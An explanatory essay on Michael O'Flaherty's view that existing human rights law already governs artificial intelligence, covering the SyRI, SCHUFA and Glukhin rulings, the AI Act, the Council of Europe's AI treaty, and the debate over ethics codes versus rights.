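# Michael O'Flaherty's argument that existing human rights law already governs artificial intelligence

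## O'Flaherty's two offices and the law the argument relies on

Michael O'Flaherty is an Irish human rights lawyer and, since April 2024, the Commissioner for Human Rights of the Council of Europe, a Strasbourg organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. He has argued for years that human rights law already covers artificial intelligence (AI). On this view, a government that uses an algorithm to score benefit claimants, or a company that uses one to screen job applicants, must obey treaties and statutes that predate the technology, and new rules should fill the gaps those laws leave. He told Walsh (2024), in *'AI could transform our world but has enormous risks'*, that the "most obvious guardrail" is for states to honour the human rights commitments they have already made. How much that would achieve depends on what those commitments are, whom they bind, and how judges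 apply them to actual AI systems.

### Two offices that cannot give orders

O'Flaherty came to AI late in a career spent in human rights institutions. According to the Council of Europe, he worked for the UN's human rights office in countries such as Sierra Leone and Bosnia and Herzegovina, sat on the UN Human Rights Committee from 2004 to 2012, led the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission from 2011 to 2013, and held chairs in human rights at Nottingham and Galway. He became director of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) in Vienna in December 2015, and his term ended on 15 December 2023 (FRA, 2023). In January 2024, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) elected him Commissioner for Human Rights with 104 votes, against 70 and 37 for the other two candidates. He serves a single six-year term that began on 1 April 2024, according to PACE's *Michael O’Flaherty elected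 Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights*.

FRA does research and gives advice. *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/555* (Council of the European Union, 2022) last amended its mandate, which lets it collect data, run surveys and publish opinions on fundamental rights, the EU's name for human rights guarantees in its own law. It may comment on a draft EU law only if an EU institution asks it to. It may not say whether an EU act is legal or whether a member state has broken the EU treaties. Molnár (2026), a legal researcher at the agency who writes in a personal capacity, lists its lack of enforcement powers, small budget and dependence on requests among the constraints on its impact.

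The Commissioner has more freedom to act but still cannot issue binding orders. The resolution that set up the office (Council of Europe, 1999) makes it a "non-judicial institution" and bars it from taking up individual complaints. The Commissioner may contact governments directly and issue recommendations, opinions and reports, and member states must supply the information the office asks for. The Commissioner also visits every member state, including its prisons, psychiatric hospitals and asylum centres. According to the Council of Europe, the Commissioner can also intervene as a third party in cases before the European Court of Human Rights, in writing or at a hearing, though the judges are free to disagree. O'Flaherty's claim that the law already covers AI is therefore an expert's interpretation, which governments and companies can ignore until a court or regulator adopts it.

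### Whom each law binds

FRA's *Getting the future right* (2020), a report on AI with a foreword by O'Flaherty, sets out the law in layers. The top layer is the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (the EU Charter) and the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention), a 1950 treaty. Next come the main UN human rights treaties, then EU statutes on data protection and discrimination, then national law. The report also singles out consumer protection as especially relevant to businesses. O'Flaherty's speeches draw on the same list.

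| Law | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| The Convention | The 46 member states of the Council of Europe | National courts, then the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg |
| EU Charter | EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law | National courts and the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg |
| UN human rights treaties | The states that have ratified each treaty | UN expert committees, whose findings lack the force of a court judgment; national courts in some countries |
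| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Companies and public bodies that handle personal data | National data protection authorities and courts |
| Consumer law | Businesses that deal with consumers, mostly through national laws based on EU directives | National consumer authorities and courts |
| Equality law | Employers and providers of goods and services, again mostly through national laws | Courts, with support from national equality bodies |

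The Convention is a treaty among states, so people can bring complaints to the Strasbourg court only against states, not companies. It affects companies indirectly, because states have what lawyers call a positive obligation to protect people's rights actively, including against harm by private companies. Suppose a bank's credit model turns people down because of their ethnic origin. A rejected applicant would sue the bank at home, under national equality law. If that law did not cover the case, or the courts would not apply it, the applicant could then complain in Strasbourg that the state had failed to protect them. If the applicant won, the judgment would be against the state, not the bank, and the state might have to change its law. This route is slow. Because the Convention, on this reading, requires states to pass adequate laws, someone can hold that human rights law already applies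 to AI and still ask governments for more legislation.

The GDPR, by contrast, is an EU regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies directly, without a national law in between. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), a judgment on a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, gives a small example. A Dutch statute required claims already pending in May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, to stay under the older rules. The judges refused to apply that provision because the GDPR took precedence over it.

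The GDPR requires those who handle personal data to be open about it, to collect it for a stated purpose and to take no more than that purpose needs. Where the risk to people is high, they must assess the impact beforehand. The GDPR also prohibits, with exceptions, fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The bank's rejected applicant could therefore take action against the bank itself if the model alone had made the decision and no exception applied. The GDPR covers only personal data, but the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights address companies' wider effects on human rights. Under these principles, which are not binding, firms of every size should look for the harm they may do and deal with it.

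### The AI Act and the Framework Convention

Since 2024, two instruments written specifically for AI have joined the older ones. The AI Act is an EU regulation and so, like the GDPR, binds companies and public bodies directly. It bans a handful of uses, places heavier duties on those it classes as high-risk, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models. It came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages and the EU has since postponed some of them. Three months later, O'Flaherty called the Act an important precedent and told Walsh that it was "way too early" to judge how it worked in practice.

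The other is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that commits the states joining it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Negotiators disagreed over how far it should cover private companies. In a statement published by the Council of Europe, O'Flaherty's predecessor as Commissioner asked for a positive obligation on states to protect people from all human rights violations, whether committed by public or private bodies. The final text lets governments choose how to deal with the private sector, and their choices differ, as the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* show. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures".

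The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). As of December 2026, the EU and twenty states have signed it, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan. Albania was the latest to sign, in June 2026. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial meeting hosted by the Council of Europe in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three member states must still ratify. Until the treaty is in force, anyone who wants to challenge a European government's algorithm under a human rights treaty has to use an older one.

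### When a state may limit a right: the SyRI ruling

Under the old treaties, a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions, but a state can restrict most rights to protect other interests if it passes a test. For the right to respect for private life, the test is in the second paragraph of Article 8 of the Convention. The interference must have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee how it may affect them. It must serve a legitimate aim from a fixed list, which includes public safety and the country's economic well-being. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society". Courts take this to mean that the interference must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate, which requires that it go no further than the aim justifies and that no milder measure would do.

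SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, shows the test at work on a scoring system. Under a law in force from 2014, Dutch municipalities, the tax administration, benefit agencies and others could ask the social affairs minister to link their records and search them for signs of fraud. Seventeen categories of data were eligible, including work, housing, debts, education, benefits and health insurance status. The process ran in two phases:

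1. A foundation working for the minister replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the records through a risk model. Each indicator in the model carried points, more of them the less likely the circumstance was to occur. Cases that scored below a preset cut-off dropped out. The foundation decoded the rest.
2. An analysis unit at the labour inspectorate looked at those cases and decided which people deserved a "risk report", a notice that they were worth investigating.

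The ministry could keep such a report for two years. No rule obliged anyone to tell the person concerned.

A group of civil society organisations, supported by a trade union federation, sued the State in 2018. Both sides accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, but the extent of the interference was harder to establish. The State described the model as a simple decision tree and denied any use of deep learning. The Hague District Court took the denial as a working assumption but noted that the legislation left room for deep learning later. The court could not check the State's description because the State would not disclose the model or its indicators, saying that citizens would adjust their behaviour to them.

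The judges then applied the test in order. They left open whether the law was clear enough, because the legislation failed a later part of the test anyway. The Strasbourg judges had done the same with the corresponding question in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, a 2008 case about the retention of fingerprints and DNA. The court found the aim legitimate because a welfare system that people pay for together depends on keeping fraud down. It also accepted that there was a pressing social need. The State put welfare fraud at between half a billion and one billion euros, with another 153 million in social security fraud, and the claimants did not contest the figures. The claimants objected that SyRI's projects had produced no results, but the court answered that, under Strasbourg case law, a state does not have to prove beforehand that an instrument works.

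The judges found SyRI disproportionate, mostly because of its secrecy. The legislation did not specify which facts could raise a person's risk, what kind of algorithm the model used or how officials had validated it. People could not contest a risk report against them and might not know it existed. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that it would link fraud with low income or an immigrant background. They did not find that it had done so, but no outsider could test the model to rule this out. The inspectorate's manual check did not help, because its selection method was also secret.

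The volume of data was also a problem. The court found it "hard to imagine" a type of personal data that SyRI could not take in. Each agency judged whether its own records were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined file before a project began. A steering group advised the minister, but its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud.

The SyRI judgment is strong evidence for O'Flaherty's argument, within limits. The judges decided the case in 2020, before the AI Act existed, using a treaty from 1950. They read the GDPR's principles of transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation into that treaty without deciding whether SyRI broke the GDPR. By the State's account, SyRI was hardly AI, but an objection to scoring that nobody can inspect applies at least as well to machine learning, whose workings are often harder to explain. The case is less useful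 against companies because the defendant was a state answering for its own legislation. The court also said that risk profiling by public authorities does not breach Article 8 as such, so a government could try again with better safeguards.

The court declared the SyRI provisions to have no binding effect. The government did not appeal, so the ruling is final, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. The court refused to order the State to reveal the risk models used in two earlier projects, noting that a separate administrative procedure existed for that, and it refused to order the destruction of the data already collected. It also turned away two individual claimants, both authors, because they had not shown that SyRI had ever processed their data, which seems hard to prove when the system notified nobody.

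## The argument that existing law applies, and how far that law reaches

The judges in the SyRI case applied a 1950 treaty to a scoring system. O'Flaherty thinks existing law can be applied to AI in general in the same way, and he has developed this argument in speeches and interviews over five years.

### From human-made machines to a duty to regulate

O'Flaherty made the first part of the argument on 14 December 2020, when FRA presented a study of how companies and public bodies use AI. In *Doing AI the European way*, O'Flaherty (2020) started from the premise that AI is "human-made, human-fed and human-driven", not magic. Since people build these systems and decide where to use them, the law that governs people's conduct covers what they do with AI. He added his agency's long-standing adage that human rights apply online as they do offline. It follows, he said, that the state's duty comes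 "centre stage". Private firms develop much of the technology, but under human rights law the state is responsible for whether people can enjoy their rights.

O'Flaherty said in November 2022 that "the state has no choice, it has to regulate", because the Convention requires states to protect people's rights and algorithms affect those rights. He was speaking at the Web Summit, a technology fair in Lisbon, in an interview that FRA published as *Automating Human Rights* (2022). But he thought Netflix's film suggestions needed no heavy-handed intervention, and that no regulator could examine every AI application. He therefore liked the pyramid in the draft AI Act, which left harmless uses largely to self-regulation and increased outside scrutiny as the risk rose.

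A duty to protect human rights does not clearly establish a duty to regulate AI, because a state may be able to meet its positive obligation without a new AI statute. A government could argue that its equality and data protection laws already provide enough protection, and O'Flaherty's own claim that existing law applies gives that argument some support. To justify new rules, he has to show that existing ones do not protect people adequately.

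In *Keynote address*, delivered to a conference of parliamentarians in London on 15 December 2025, O'Flaherty (2025) said that Europe is not in "some kind of legal terra nullius", a territory without law. He listed the familiar laws, from the Convention to consumer law, but said this "was not going to be enough" and asked for "targeted filling of the gaps". His main examples are the Framework Convention and the AI Act.

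This position combines three separate claims: that existing law applies to AI, that it is specific enough for a developer or an official to know what to do, and that somebody enforces it. O'Flaherty asserts the first without reservation and concedes gaps in specificity and enforcement, though his descriptions of the size of those gaps have varied. In October 2025, two months before the London speech, he called the European framework "robust" and named implementation as the immediate challenge, according to the Council of Europe's *The human line* (2025). The full report, his summary of a consultation with experts, concluded that the current rules were "sufficient" for the risks of emerging AI.

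The statements are compatible if "not enough" describes the law before 2024 and "robust" describes it with the two new instruments added. Even then, the October report calls for a liability framework for harm from general-purpose AI and for clear rules on what AI providers owe their users, which suggests that the law is still not sufficient. The London speech also raises problems that better implementation alone would not fix.

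### Seven elements of effective oversight

Most of those complaints appear in O'Flaherty's list of seven things he thinks effective oversight of AI needs. He graded Europe's record on most of the seven.

| Element | What O'Flaherty asks for | His verdict, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A wide definition of AI; rules for the public and private sectors and for security and military uses | Definition "more or less achieved"; "not so good" at covering both sectors; "bad" at security and military uses |
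| Breadth of risk | Attention to every risk to human well-being, with the human rights treaties as the map | "Patchy" |
| Testing | Checks on compliance with human rights throughout a system's life | "Very difficult"; both states and industry want more help |
| Regulators | Strong mandates, enough money and expertise, and a role for national human rights institutions | "Very uneven"; only Ireland, the Netherlands and Denmark have given those institutions such a role |
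| Remedies | People who know that they can seek redress, and can get it | "Patchy progress" |
| Human control | Overseers with the skill and power to intervene, who do not treat the machine as a friend | No grade |
| Transparency | Enough access to algorithms for oversight and control | No grade, but he calls industry's "magic box" talk unacceptable |

Only the definition of AI comes close to being satisfactory. For testing, he recommends HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for human rights impact assessment, which he thinks too few people know about. Four of the seven items were already in the conclusions of his December 2020 speech: mandatory risk assessment, stronger monitoring bodies, better remedies and transparency. He was still asking for all four in the second speech five years later, after the EU had adopted the AI Act and the Council of Europe had adopted its AI treaty.

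He has some evidence that outsiders can examine an algorithm. In Lisbon he described FRA's tests of software for detecting hate speech, which flagged the sentence "I hate Jews" but let it through once the researchers added the word "love". FRA also studied predictive policing, where feedback loops reinforced the bias in the data until the software sent officers to the wrong parts of the city. Such tests can expose faults without any company's cooperation, but they do not determine how much a company must disclose about its model. O'Flaherty admitted in the same interview that the minimum acceptable level of disclosure was still unresolved.

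### Courts and governments on whether the law applies

SyRI was a government system, but the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has since applied existing law to scoring by a private company, SCHUFA, which rates the creditworthiness of people in Germany. A lender had turned down a person identified as OQ after a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told OQ the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse and went to court when the commissioner declined to act. In October 2021 the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether a score falls under the GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions. SCHUFA argued that the lender makes the decision.

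In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The court reasoned that SCHUFA's reading would leave applicants with no way to get an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the company that had calculated it would not owe them one.

The ruling supports O'Flaherty's claim that existing law applies to AI, because it applied the GDPR, a regulation from 2016, to a company's statistical model. But the GDPR is a detailed statute, and no equivalent exists for AI that does not process personal data. Lenders can also still argue that their staff weigh the score against other information. The Wiesbaden court had waited more than two years for an interpretation of one GDPR article. It still had to examine whether German law contained a suitable exception,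 as the law firm Heuking noted in *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023).

Five months before the SCHUFA ruling, the European Court of Human Rights had applied the Convention itself to facial recognition in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). The applicant had travelled on the Moscow underground with a cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison. Police used facial recognition to identify the applicant, and a Russian court convicted him of failing to give notice of a solo demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object". The European Court unanimously found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression. It considered the processing of his data "particularly intrusive" because his protest had been peaceful and had endangered nobody. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, describe the judgment as the court's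 first on the technology.

Glukhin had trouble proving that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not oblige them to record it or tell him. The Strasbourg judges accepted that the police had used it, partly because nothing else explained how quickly they had found him. The Hague court had been stricter about proof with the two individual claimants against SyRI. If other courts follow Strasbourg, governments will be less able to protect themselves from such claims by keeping their use of the technology secret.

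The judgment has probably changed very little in Russia. The Council of Europe had expelled the country in March 2022, more than a year before the ruling. The court kept its power to rule on acts from before Russia's withdrawal, as the Federal Bar Association's *Glukhin v. Russia* explains, but it has no practical means of making Russia comply. The Council of Europe reports that human rights in Russia have continued to deteriorate since the expulsion. The ruling matters more in the 46 remaining member states, whose courts can cite it against their own police, though it does not forbid facial recognition as such.

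Governments outside Europe also accept the claim, at least formally. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. In *Towards a global AI human rights law*, a commentary for the Institute for Ethics in AI, the law professor Yuval Shany describes it as the council's first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI and human rights. The resolution reaffirms that international law applies to AI from design through to use, and calls on states to consider human rights when they write their own rules and to take appropriate measures against harm. Shany welcomes it but thinks it falls short in several ways. Resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and governments can fairly easily agree to a text that leaves each of them to judge what is appropriate. Its adoption is good evidence that few governments now want to be seen denying that the law applies, but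 does much less to show that they will act on it.

### Why applicable law can still fail to protect people

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, existing law applied but did not help the families. The tax authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded their childcare benefits back, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. In Lisbon, O'Flaherty blamed a biased algorithm that had taken payments away from members of racial minorities. He thought the bias was unintended, and said that feedback loops had made the system "more and more racist as time went on" while nobody noticed. He gave the software too much of the blame, because a harsh benefits law and the officials who applied it also did a great deal of the damage. The Convention and the Dutch constitution prohibited discrimination throughout, but nobody enforced that prohibition in time.

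FRA's field research suggests that such failures happen partly because many of the people who build and use these systems do not know what the law requires of them. For the study that O'Flaherty presented in 2020, the agency interviewed 91 people who worked with AI in companies and public bodies, along with 10 experts, in five EU countries. Interviewees valued AI mostly for its efficiency, which worried him because people in a hurry make mistakes. Those in the private sector tended to think that privacy was the only right at stake and were, in O'Flaherty's word, "naive" about the neutrality of technology. He later said that people in industry knew they should not use gender to select candidates, but some had not realized that shoe size could reveal it.

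FRA (2025) published a follow-up in December 2025, two years after O'Flaherty left. Its researchers held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden about systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk, in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. Providers were now generally aware of discrimination as well as privacy risks, but many still did not know how to assess or reduce other risks systematically. For example, makers of software that assesses children's reading often failed to consider its effect on the right to education. Many providers relied on human oversight as a safeguard, although overseers may trust the output too much or miss its errors.

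A treaty can guarantee education, but the developer of the reading software needs more specific guidance on what to measure, in which groups of children, and what error rate is too high. The AI Act is more detailed, but it lets organisations use what FRA calls a "filter" to take a system out of the high-risk category if it does only simple or preparatory work, such as file handling. FRA fears that a loose reading of this filter would create loopholes.

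Neither study can show how common these failings are. The samples are small and the two studies cover mostly different countries, so the apparent progress on discrimination may not be a trend. People who agree to talk to a human rights agency may also care more about rights than most, in which case the typical developer knows less than the interviewees did.

British legislators reached a similar view. At the London conference, O'Flaherty had praised an inquiry by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which took more than 70 written submissions and reported nine months later. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee accepts that many laws may already apply to some AI systems but calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused". Several regulators each handle some of the harm, and nobody coordinates them. The committee also found that large developers are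 too free to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often worse placed to prevent harm. It wants a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. O'Flaherty reaches the same conclusion, though the committee puts more emphasis on what existing law fails to do.

### Does regulation hold back innovation?

Opponents of further rules say that regulation makes Europe less competitive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems. O'Flaherty accepts that Europe lags behind the United States in innovation but denies that regulation is to blame.

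O'Flaherty relies on an article by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. In London, he said Bradford attributes Europe's lag to shallow and fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy laws, a risk-averse culture, immigration policies that keep skilled people out, and the lack of a digital single market. If that is right, repealing the AI Act would leave the main obstacles in place. But bankruptcy and immigration rules are regulation too, so the list is a defence only of digital rules. It also doesn't prove that digital rules do no harm.

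O'Flaherty also said in 2022 that respect for human rights makes technology more trustworthy, and therefore more attractive and, in the long run, more successful. In London he cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found that the public demands safe and well-regulated AI. This is evidence of what people want from government, but not of whether they would choose a safer product over a cheaper or more capable one.

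His last example is China, which he called the most regulated AI industry on Earth and one of the most creative. His own report of October 2025 had called the Chinese system DeepSeek the world's most regulated language model, but added that China's detailed standards on algorithms and training data came "without due consideration for human rights". He left out that qualification in London. China is a fair counterexample to the claim that strict rules always stifle innovation, but it does not support rights-based rules in particular. Chinese experience is little guide to the burdens of having to explain a decision to the person it affects, or let that person challenge it, because these differ from the burdens of having to satisfy the state.

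O'Flaherty's main argument does not depend on the economic case. Asked in 2022 how Europe should balance rights against innovation, he said that even if respect for rights did not pay off commercially, "we've no choice", because states have a duty to protect people. The economic case matters for persuading governments that already accept this duty and want to fulfil it as cheaply as possible.

### The 2026 warning and the digital omnibus

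Many European governments wanted fewer digital rules when O'Flaherty published a report on generative AI on 17 March 2026. The report was based on a consultation the previous November with civil society organisations, which described a surge in lobbying by technology companies while civil society funding was in crisis. The push to roll back rules "risks sending a disastrous message that human rights are secondary to deregulation", he said, according to the Council of Europe. He wanted Europe to enforce its existing laws consistently. The report also asks for new safeguards, including opt-in consent for the use of personal data, mandatory safety by design in AI products for children, and a ban on uses that carry a serious risk of human rights violations.

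The European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, the EU's simplification package, in November 2025. Its AI half is now law and has applied since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting and credit-scoring software, were due in August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products have moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because technical standards were missing. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

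So far the omnibus has postponed more safeguards than it has removed. It exempts machinery from the direct application of the AI Act, as the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. It also bans, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Raposo thinks the changes are cosmetic and says that Brussels has only given itself more time. The delay matters to people affected by high-risk AI because it postpones the duty on certain users to assess the technology's impact on fundamental rights, a duty that O'Flaherty's October 2025 report had called crucial. Until December 2027, a job applicant rejected by CV-sorting software will have to rely mainly on equality law and the GDPR.

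The other half of the omnibus would amend the GDPR, the law that the judges used against SCHUFA. EU member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and still have to settle the text with the European Parliament. They would keep the current definition of personal data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), which quotes the Irish minister Helen McEntee promising "high standards for data privacy". They would also open more personal data to AI training, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, thinks the plan would weaken data protection.

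## Human rights law compared with ethics codes

While courts were applying old laws to scoring systems and facial recognition, governments and companies mostly discussed AI as a matter of ethics. They drew up lists of principles, such as fairness and transparency, and usually left it to developers to follow them. O'Flaherty thinks this gave ethics too large a role.

### O'Flaherty's objection

In *Protecting Human Rights in the Digital Age*, a speech in Dublin on 26 September 2023, O'Flaherty called ethics and human rights two of the most prominent frames for controlling AI and regretted that ethics dominated. He described ethics as "an inherently subjective area", in which one person's sense of right may differ from another's. This makes it "malleable", so people can steer it towards the outcome they want, and he suggested that this explains its popularity. He said human rights offer a "far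 more sturdy" basis because states negotiated them, courts and monitoring bodies uphold them, and every violation should have a remedy. He repeated the argument in a speech at the Irish embassy in Paris on 30 January 2025, which the Council of Europe published as *Human rights oversight of artificial intelligence*, and added that national human rights institutions could advise potential victims of AI misuse on going to court.

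O'Flaherty wanted to keep ethics. In both speeches he said human rights should be at the centre, but "it is not a competition". In Dublin he also criticised his fellow human rights advocates, who he said had been "great on the rhetoric" but had "failed to show, in concrete measures," how their standards apply to AI. Later, in Paris, he described the problem as a "lack of understanding or at least of clarity" and blamed no one in particular.

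The Dublin admission weakens O'Flaherty's explanation of why ethics came to dominate. If human rights lawyers had little practical guidance to offer, officials and engineers may have turned to ethics because it was more usable rather than because it was easier to bend. Both explanations could be true, and neither speech contains evidence to distinguish them.

### The case for ethics codes

Supporters of ethics codes can argue first that codes can be in place sooner than legislation. The European Commission's expert group on AI, with 52 members from business, universities and civil society, first met in June 2018 and published its ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019, after more than 500 people and organisations had commented on a draft. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The Act's rules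 for high-risk hiring software start in December 2027, more than eight years after the guidelines.

O'Flaherty can reply that equality law and the GDPR applied all along. But the guidelines also came with a list of practical questions for developers. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), organisations tested the list in 2019, and the group released a final version as a self-assessment checklist in July 2020. The checklist is close to the "drilled down" guidance that O'Flaherty said human rights advocates had failed to provide.

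Codes can also cover conduct that is lawful but wrong. The legal scholar Sartor (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, gives the example of targeted advertising that exploits consumers without being misleading or aggressive enough to break consumer law. Sartor thinks banning everything unethical would be a mistake, because the state would interfere constantly in people's lives and enforce moral views that many of them reject. On this view, a platform may have a moral duty to act against all hate speech but a legal duty to act only against the most extreme, since a broad legal duty with heavy penalties could also suppress legitimate speech.

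Finally, governments with very different legal systems can agree on a code. In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers eleven policy areas, including gender, the environment and culture, and avoids a fixed definition of AI because the technology will change. UNESCO describes the text in a flyer as anticipating "moral obligations yet to be codified". The Council of Europe's AI treaty, by contrast, has only one ratification. Agreement came more easily at UNESCO partly because states committed to less. They apply the recommendation "on a voluntary basis", and it is still not binding.

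Both texts, however, rely on human rights law for much of their authority. The EU group derived four principles from the EU Charter and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people should be able to understand how an AI system reached a decision about them. Smuha, who coordinated the work of the group's 52 experts, credits this rights-based approach with helping them find common ground (*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). UNESCO's recommendation cites the main human rights treaties and tells states to apply it in conformity with those treaties. O'Flaherty's charge of subjectivity therefore applies better to companies' own codes than to the two best-known public ones.

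### Ethics washing

Critics of voluntary codes often complain of "ethics washing", but they use the term for two different things. Smuha uses it to mean offering ethical principles instead of regulation, to avoid binding rules. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024), a paper from Trinity College Dublin, uses it to mean professing values that play no part in product decisions.

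There is some evidence of attempts to avoid regulation. The Dublin paper cites a count of at least 84 voluntary codes and notes that advocates of self-regulation presented such codes as a reason not to legislate. But the number of codes does not prove a motive, and not all companies opposed legislation. The same paper reports that ten organisations in Europe and the United States formally supported laws on high-risk AI. An industry association later warned that the 2023 amendments to the draft AI Act could be disastrous for the European economy, so support for regulation in principle did not always extend to the proposed text.

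Showing that codes have no effect on products is harder. Many companies write their own codes and oversee their own compliance, and in the think-tank paper *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, Saslow and Lorenz (2019) complain that the principles are unclear and that nobody can enforce them. This is good evidence of weak accountability, but not of how often a code changed what a developer built. The Dublin paper concedes that the sincerity and practical impact of codes are difficult to measure.

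Commenters on the first draft of the EU guidelines, from December 2018, also said that it confused law with ethics and might encourage ethics washing. The group responded by appointing a small legal task force. The final version separates "lawful" from "ethical" AI, requires both, and states that it is not intended to replace legislation. The digital rights organisation Access Now was still not satisfied, even though one of its staff sat on the group. In *Laying down the law on AI*, it objected that the Commission had appointed mostly business representatives and that the guidelines did not explain what the law required. But it welcomed the use of the EU Charter, which it thought would make the principles easier to turn into regulation.

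In June 2019 the same group recommended that the EU explore binding rules, including mandatory traceability and audits for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. The AI Act later turned several of the guidelines' requirements, such as human oversight and technical robustness, into legal duties for high-risk systems. Its Recital 27, part of the explanatory text before the articles, also lists all seven requirements as non-binding principles and makes them a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. The guidelines did not prevent binding rules, whatever some members of the group may have hoped, so they are a poor example of ethics washing in Smuha's sense.

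References to human rights can also be empty. O'Flaherty said in Dublin that almost every AI strategy contains a "rhetorical reference" to human rights, and he wanted to turn those references into practice.

### Are rights less malleable than ethics?

In Paris, O'Flaherty called the human rights framework "objective" and sturdy. Yet he said in both speeches that human rights law is "rarely about absolutes", and gave the example of Covid restrictions, which he thought governments had sometimes imposed "a bit too enthusiastically". If governments can misjudge how far to limit a right, rights leave room for judgement, and the proportionality test requires it. Access Now was wrong to write that human rights command adherence "in all circumstances", because only a few do.

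Sartor goes further and treats rights as open-ended goals, to be achieved as far as circumstances allow, which makes them look a lot like ethical principles. Sartor also notes that people who agree on a list of ethical values still disagree about how to balance them, for instance over whether a government should use AI to track people with a contagious disease. A judge would have to weigh privacy against public health in the same case.

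Defenders of rights can reply that judges work under constraints. Sartor explains that legal arguments have to stay connected to authoritative sources and accepted methods of interpretation. Judges must also give reasons and deal with earlier rulings, and the losing side can often appeal. A company that applies its own code, however, judges its own case and can rewrite the code if the answer is inconvenient.

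Facial recognition is a good test of this reply. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal in London found that the South Wales police had breached privacy and equality law in their use of live facial recognition. The European Court of Human Rights then held in *Glukhin* that such technology needs detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse. Police lawyers now have much more guidance than the general right to privacy gave them. But the Society for Computers and Law's *Human Rights and Technology* (2023) points out that *Glukhin* did not settle when the public interest justifies facial recognition. Rights become more definite as courts decide more cases, so on a new question human rights law may be no clearer than a good ethics code.

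Courts can also overturn precedents. Saslow and Lorenz cited *Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court's 1973 abortion ruling, as evidence that human rights standards are enforceable, but the court overturned it in 2022.

O'Flaherty's claim is therefore strongest as a claim about institutions. A right may be as vague as an ethical principle, but courts make it harder for those applying it to interpret it to suit themselves. Much of that advantage disappears where no case reaches a court.

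### What ethics adds once everyone obeys the law

AI can cause harm without violating any individual's rights. Sartor observes that a general duty to make AI robust or environmentally friendly protects a collective interest, and that a developer can breach it without affecting any particular person. Legislators can still impose such duties by statute, as the AI Act does for robustness. But somebody must first argue that the interest deserves protection, as UNESCO's recommendation does for ecosystems and animal welfare, which human rights treaties were not written to protect.

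Access Now accepts open-ended ethical reflection, but "only after we have ticked all the boxes" for legal compliance. That order is sensible for a company but less sensible for a parliament, which needs ethical arguments to decide what the law should require.

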